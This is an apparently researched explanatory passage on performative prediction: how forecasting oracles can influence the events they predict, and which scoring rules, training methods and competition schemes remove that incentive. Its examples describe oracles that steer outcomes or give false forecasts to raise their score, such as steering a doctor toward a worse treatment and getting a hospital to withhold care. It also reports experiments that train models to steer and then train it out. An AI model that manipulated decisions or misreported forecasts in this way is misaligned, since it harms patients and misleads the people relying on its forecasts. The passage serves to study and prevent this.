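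No-regret learning can guarantee that an oracle's average error goes to zero even if its forecasts never converge. Regret is the gap between the oracle's total score and a rival's, and a no-regret method brings the average gap to zero. Treutlein and Hudson compare the oracle with a rival who knows the real probability f(p) after the oracle announces p, but not the outcome, and who is scored on the outcomes that the oracle's announcements produced. They proved that, if f is continuous and the scores are suitably bounded, average regret goes to zero exactly when the average error |f(p) − p| does. The oracle may still jump from one fixed point to another. If the rival were instead scored on the outcomes that its own forecasts would have caused, only a score-maximising oracle would have no regret.

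Farina and Perdomo compare against a weaker rival, which must use a single model throughout, and this lets them avoid any assumption about how people respond. They proved that choosing at random among the models produced by any no-regret method is stable up to the average regret, meaning that no single alternative would have had a noticeably lower error on the resulting data. In the traffic example, alternating between 0% and 100% fails this test, because its squared error is 1 every time, while always predicting 50% would have given 0.25 on the same outcomes. The earlier coin toss between 49% and 51% passes, because its error of 0.26 is barely above the 0.25 of the best constant forecast.

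### How score maximisation comes back

These guarantees depend on how the trainer calculates each adjustment. A policy-gradient method tries different forecasts and makes those that scored well more likely. The forecasts influence the outcomes they are scored on, so this method rewards steering. Another method learns to estimate the average score for every possible announcement and picks the one with the highest estimate. In the example with one fixed point, it would learn 0.84 for 80% and 0.85125 for 95%, and choose 95%.

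The steering term can also return through an outer loop such as a hyperparameter search, which developers often use to try many settings of a learning algorithm and keep the best. Treutlein and Hudson observe that if developers judge each setting by its total score in use, the search favours algorithms that maximise S(p, f(p)), even if every update includes a stop-gradient. Inspecting the training step would therefore not be enough to rule out score maximisation.

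### The bank run under both objectives

The two objectives can treat the newspaper's bank-run forecast, which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, very differently. Repeated retraining from 50% gives 47.6%, then 44.6%, and reaches 11.6% after ten rounds as it approaches 10%. From 70% it gives 71.8%, then 73.8%, and reaches 88.0% after ten rounds as it approaches 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable because the slope of f there is 1.225, so any small deviation grows. If an oracle starts at 59%, the bank probably ends up surviving, and if it starts at 61%, the bank probably ends up failing, though the training is not designed to produce either result.

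| Method | Final announcement | Real chance of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| Retraining from 70% | 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| Maximising the quadratic score | 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

A score-maximising oracle that searches the whole range settles on the same announcement wherever it starts. It announces that a run is certain, which makes the real chance 94.6%. Among the announcements that leave the bank likely to survive, the best is about 3%, which makes the chance about 8% and scores 0.922. Under the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for certainty that proves wrong, the best announcement is still about 97%, and the real chance is then about 94%.

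The exponential rule would bring the announcement close to 90%, where it would be nearly accurate, but the bank would still probably fail. The mirror-image rule, which favours low probabilities, would bring it close to 10%. To choose the right rule, the designer has to know in advance which outcome is better.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

Another approach is to ask for a separate probability for each possible response to the forecast, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) study in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose many Covid-19 cases are certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and policymakers impose distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many cases above 50%. No single probability is then accurate. But the oracle can correctly forecast a 100% chance without distancing and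 a 0% chance with it, and both forecasts remain correct whatever the policymakers do.

Such a forecast has one correct answer if the response accounts for the forecast's entire effect on the outcome, and the response and outcome have no hidden common cause. Boeken and colleagues proved that, when one knows only which variables can influence which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds. They concede that the condition may be hard to justify in practice. For example, a forecast of a bank run conditional on a government guarantee would not meet it if depositors also reacted directly to the forecast.

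Even when a question is well defined, an oracle can score higher by giving a false forecast. In a medical version of one of their examples, two treatments have real recovery rates of 50% and 25%, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest oracle leads the doctor to the first treatment and gets an expected quadratic score of 0.75. If it instead forecasts 20% for the first treatment and 25% for the second, the doctor picks the second, which halves the patient's chance of recovery, and the oracle's expected score rises to 0.8125. Its forecast for the chosen treatment is accurate, and nobody tests the false one. In other cases, the oracle scores higher by misstating even the probability that people will check. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules, apart from trivial ones, cannot guarantee correct forecasts across all the ways people might respond.

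Their first solution rewards the oracle for how well the decision turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the medical case, if recovery is worth 1 point and the quadratic score is multiplied by 0.2, an honest forecast scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 and the lie scores 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125. The multiplier must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two options, so the designer must know a lower bound on that difference. The method also assumes that the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best according to the forecast. Because the oracle's reward depends on the outcome, any mistake in defining a good outcome becomes part of what the oracle pursues.

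The second solution penalises only inaccuracy. For a single event, the quadratic version of the penalty is (p − f(p))², without the term for uncertainty. The evaluator does not know f(p) but can estimate the penalty from n outcomes that follow the same announcement. If r is the share of cases in which the event happened, the estimate is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in r, so the estimate is right on average for any n of at least 2. In the example with one fixed point, announcing the honest prediction of 80% now has an expected penalty of zero, while announcing 95% has an expected penalty of about 0.013. The oracle gains nothing by making the event more predictable. However, the method needs at least two comparable outcomes, and a particular bank's collapse happens only once. The method also gives all three fixed points of the bank-run function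 a penalty of zero, so it removes the incentive to choose failure but gives the oracle no reason to choose survival.

### What past data can reward

These results start from an objective and work out which forecasts it rewards. Treutlein and Hudson caution that even if training sets the right incentives on its examples, the model may pursue a different objective on new questions. On historical data, the response function is always flat, so f′(p) is zero and the steering term g(p)f′(p) vanishes whether or not the trainer uses a stop-gradient. Policy gradients, learned score estimates and ordinary gradient training then all reward the same accurate forecast.

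In the example with one fixed point, online training would correct a model that announces 95%. The event would happen only 83.75% of the time after that announcement, so the average adjustment would lower the forecast towards 80%. Training on historical records does not provide this correction.

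## What simulations and experiments show

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment that trained an oracle only on past data and then checked how it behaved once its forecasts affected events. They have calculated how inaccurate a perfect score-maximiser would be, trained small models to steer outcomes and then to stop, and measured how people respond to predictions about themselves.

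### How far off a score-maximising oracle would be

The error bounds in the previous section limit how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. To find out how inaccurate it usually is, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations that involved no training. For each response function, a program searched for the forecast with the highest expected score and measured how far that forecast was from the resulting probability.

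The single-event simulations used straight-line response functions with slopes between 0 and 1 and searched for the fixed point that produced the largest error. Up to a slope of 0.5, the largest error was as big as the bounds allow. At a slope of 0.25, that is 12.5 percentage points under the quadratic score and a little over 5 under the logarithmic score. At that slope, if 75% is the only fixed point, an oracle that maximises the logarithmic score announces about 82%, and the real chance is about 77%.

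At steeper slopes the largest error shrinks again. Under the quadratic score it is 25 points at a slope of 0.5, 12.5 points at 0.75 and zero at 1, where every forecast comes true. But the oracle may be steering the outcome more. If the slope is 0.75 and the only fixed point is 50%, the best-scoring forecasts are 0% and 100%, and announcing 100% makes the real chance 87.5%. That forecast is only 12.5 points off, but it has made the event much more predictable than a forecast of 50% would have.

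Oesterheld and colleagues also drew 1,000 random response functions for questions with five possible outcomes. Under each function, announcing that one outcome is certain leads to a random set of probabilities, and a less certain forecast leads to a weighted average of these sets. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948. They measured error as the Euclidean distance between the announced and real probabilities, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Shifting 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1.

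| Distance from the best-scoring forecast | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the real probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

A typical error was several percentage points, but far below the general bound. The error correlated only modestly (0.31) with the strength of the oracle's influence. The position of the fixed point had a larger but less consistent effect.

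These averages depend on how the simulation generated its response functions. The published figures imply an average influence of about 0.56, on a scale where L = 1 means the world can change as much as the forecast does. Many real forecasts probably have less influence, and real responses may not be linear. The simulations also assume an oracle that uses the true response function to maximise its score, so they can't show whether training would produce such an oracle.

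### Why one forecaster may lie about the options

An oracle that gives a separate forecast for each possible action can still gain by lying, as in the earlier case of the doctor and the two treatments. Hudson illustrates this with an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. It has the same probabilities of a good outcome, 50% under action 1 and 25% under action 2, but uses a logarithmic score. An honest oracle leads the decision-maker to action 1, and its expected score is

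0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the oracle claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes action 2, and the expected score rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single forecaster, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a decision-maker who always picks the action that looks best will get the one that is best. An asymmetric rule could reward good outcomes, as in the first solution by Boeken and colleagues, but someone would have to specify which outcomes are good.

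Hudson also describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the oracle gives a single figure, its best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care and the risk stays at 90%. If the hospital asks for one forecast with extra care and one without, the oracle scores best by forecasting a 90% risk without it and an even higher risk with it, so the hospital withholds care that would have saved seven in ten of these patients.

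### Making two predictors compete

Hudson's remedy is to have two predictors forecast the result of every action and to give each one its own score minus the other's:

score of predictor 1 = s(p₁, y) − s(p₂, y).

Here s is an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, p₁ and p₂ are the two predictors' forecasts for the chosen action, and y is the outcome. A predictor gains only by being more accurate than the other. Steering the decision-maker towards an easily predicted action brings no advantage, because such an action raises both terms equally.

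Suppose both predictors tell the earlier lie, that action 1 has a 20% chance. The decision-maker takes action 2, and both score zero. But if the decision-maker uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, either predictor can do better by reporting the true 50% chance for action 1. The decision-maker then takes action 1. The honest predictor's ordinary score averages −0.693 and the other's −0.916, so the honest predictor gains 0.223. Exaggerating the merits of action 2 fails similarly, because the decision-maker takes that action and the more accurate predictor scores higher.

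Hudson proved that in every equilibrium (a pair of reports that neither predictor can improve on alone), the decision-maker takes the best action and both predictors are honest about it. Among symmetric rules, only those of this zero-sum form can guarantee this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The theorem assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. In an update on the funding platform Manifund, Hudson reported finding no theoretical solution for predictors with private information, and thought one probably did not exist without unrealistic assumptions. This matters less if one model produces both forecasts, since both then draw on the same information.

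Each predictor must also treat the other's report as fixed. An acausal predictor competing with an exact copy of itself might predict that the copy's report will match its own. The two scores would then cancel for any forecast, so the rule would give the predictor no incentive to report honestly.

The decision-maker also has to describe the actions in enough detail. A diner who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the predictors free to influence the choice of dish. Adding detail makes the list of actions longer, but Hudson proved that the decision-maker can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so a million actions would take about 20 comparisons.

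Under the basic guarantee, predictors have little incentive to be accurate about actions that the decision-maker doesn't take. An older remedy is to take every action with some small probability, so that any forecast might be tested, but few people would agree to take a disastrous action even occasionally. With two competing predictors, the decision-maker can randomise among only the acceptable actions and still get honest forecasts for all of them.

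### Training models to steer, and to stop

Hudson tested competition in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to take an action the better the forecast for that action matched those preferences. Hudson trained models on a logarithmic score and deliberately passed the gradient through the decision, so training shifted the forecasts to influence the choice of action whenever this raised the score.

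In the first experiment, some models trained without competition. Others competed against a copy that made identical forecasts, or against a slightly different version of themselves. Hudson created the different version with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

Without competition, the models became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. Under both forms of competition, accuracy and results kept rising. Steering also reinforced itself without competition. The worse the models' forecast for an action, the more training pushed the decision-maker away from that action, and the less it favoured corrections that would make the action more attractive.

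This experiment shows that competition can remove a reward for steering, but not how a model trained on past data would generalise, because the models learned to steer from the gradient. Hudson repeated the tests with models that had first trained on historical data, and the results did not change much, so this earlier training gave little protection once later training rewarded steering.

The second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer and compared ways of training this out of them. Removing the gradient through the decision, so that training rewarded only accuracy, reduced steering. Competition between identical forecasts had much the same effect, because subtracting an identical score leaves almost the same gradient. Competition between two differing forecasts worked faster and achieved higher accuracy and better results for the decision-maker. Its advantage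 over removing the gradient was statistically significant.

Hudson's explanation is speculative. If a model wrongly describes an action as bad, the decision-maker rarely takes it, so there are few chances to correct the forecast in training. When two forecasts differ, the more accurate one wins if the decision-maker takes the action, so training favors making that action look attractive again. In the 2024 preprint, Hudson had suggested more simply that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions.

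Hudson compares removing the gradient to training only on historical data, so this experiment is the closest to the original question. However, its models steered by giving false forecasts about particular actions, and training could correct a false forecast whenever the decision-maker took that action. Training on historical data would not correct an oracle that was accurate about the past and steered only after release, because the oracle would make no such errors on that data. Hudson also notes that the method still needs testing in more complex environments, especially with real data.

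### People who make predictions come true

Steering also depends on how people respond. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment about a predictor that anticipates a person's choice. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

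In one of the studies, with 601 participants, 42–45% gave up the extra dollar and took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they believed a random process had filled the box. In a separate study with hypothetical scenarios, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by an AI.

Another 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the supposed AI had predicted. The program always predicted "only Box B" for 100 of them and "both boxes" for the other 101. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although it never changed its prediction for either group. The improvement came from the "both boxes" group. By the last round, only 30.6% of that group took Box B alone, so the prediction was right about 69% of the time.

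Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but learning from rewards could also explain it. Box B was always empty in that group, so people who took it alone earned nothing and had a reason to switch. This part of the research had no control group with random predictions. The researchers argued that a random generator would not convey a lasting expectation about a person's behaviour, but without that control it is hard to separate the effect of the payments from that of the AI's perceived authority.

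In either case, a prediction policy became more accurate by changing people's circumstances. A system that maximised its accuracy would have had an incentive to predict "both boxes", since "only Box B" was right only about half the time in the last round. But the program did not have that objective and did not learn from the results. The experiment shows that people can make a prediction come true, but not whether an AI would learn to exploit this.

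### Language models trained to forecast

Developers now train language models on data much like what Hudson and Treutlein had in mind. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that gives a probability p for an event and receives the reward −(p − y)², which is the quadratic score minus 1. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a smaller model trained on about 50,000 forecasting questions and 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

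*AlphaBet* (2026) also trains a model on resolved questions, but to maximise the total reward over successive forecast dates. Although this objective is non-myopic, the model cannot influence events that are already over.

There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of whether forecasting models account for the effects of their own forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, a system that lets a model gather evidence on unresolved questions and rewards it once they are resolved. This kind of training could expose a model to its own influence, but only if its forecasts reached people who could affect the events.

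*When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026) notes that evaluations typically assume a forecast does not change the outcome it predicts. It calls for records that link deployed models' forecasts to later events, so that researchers can separate a model's influence from other causes.

A related experiment, *Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026), tested whether language models forecast markets better after reading an explanation of how rising or falling prices can reinforce themselves. The explanation consistently improved forecasts of the 2008 financial crisis, but for the dot-com bubble it tended to make models predict a fall too early. The models' forecasts could not affect these past markets, so the experiment tested knowledge of feedback in general.

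A direct test could use the earlier event whose chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5p once the oracle announces p. A counterfactual oracle would announce 50%, one that looks for a fixed point would announce 60%, and one that maximises the quadratic score would announce 100%, making the real chance 80%. Researchers could describe the response function in the prompt, but a model might solve this as a maths problem and behave differently when it had to infer its influence.
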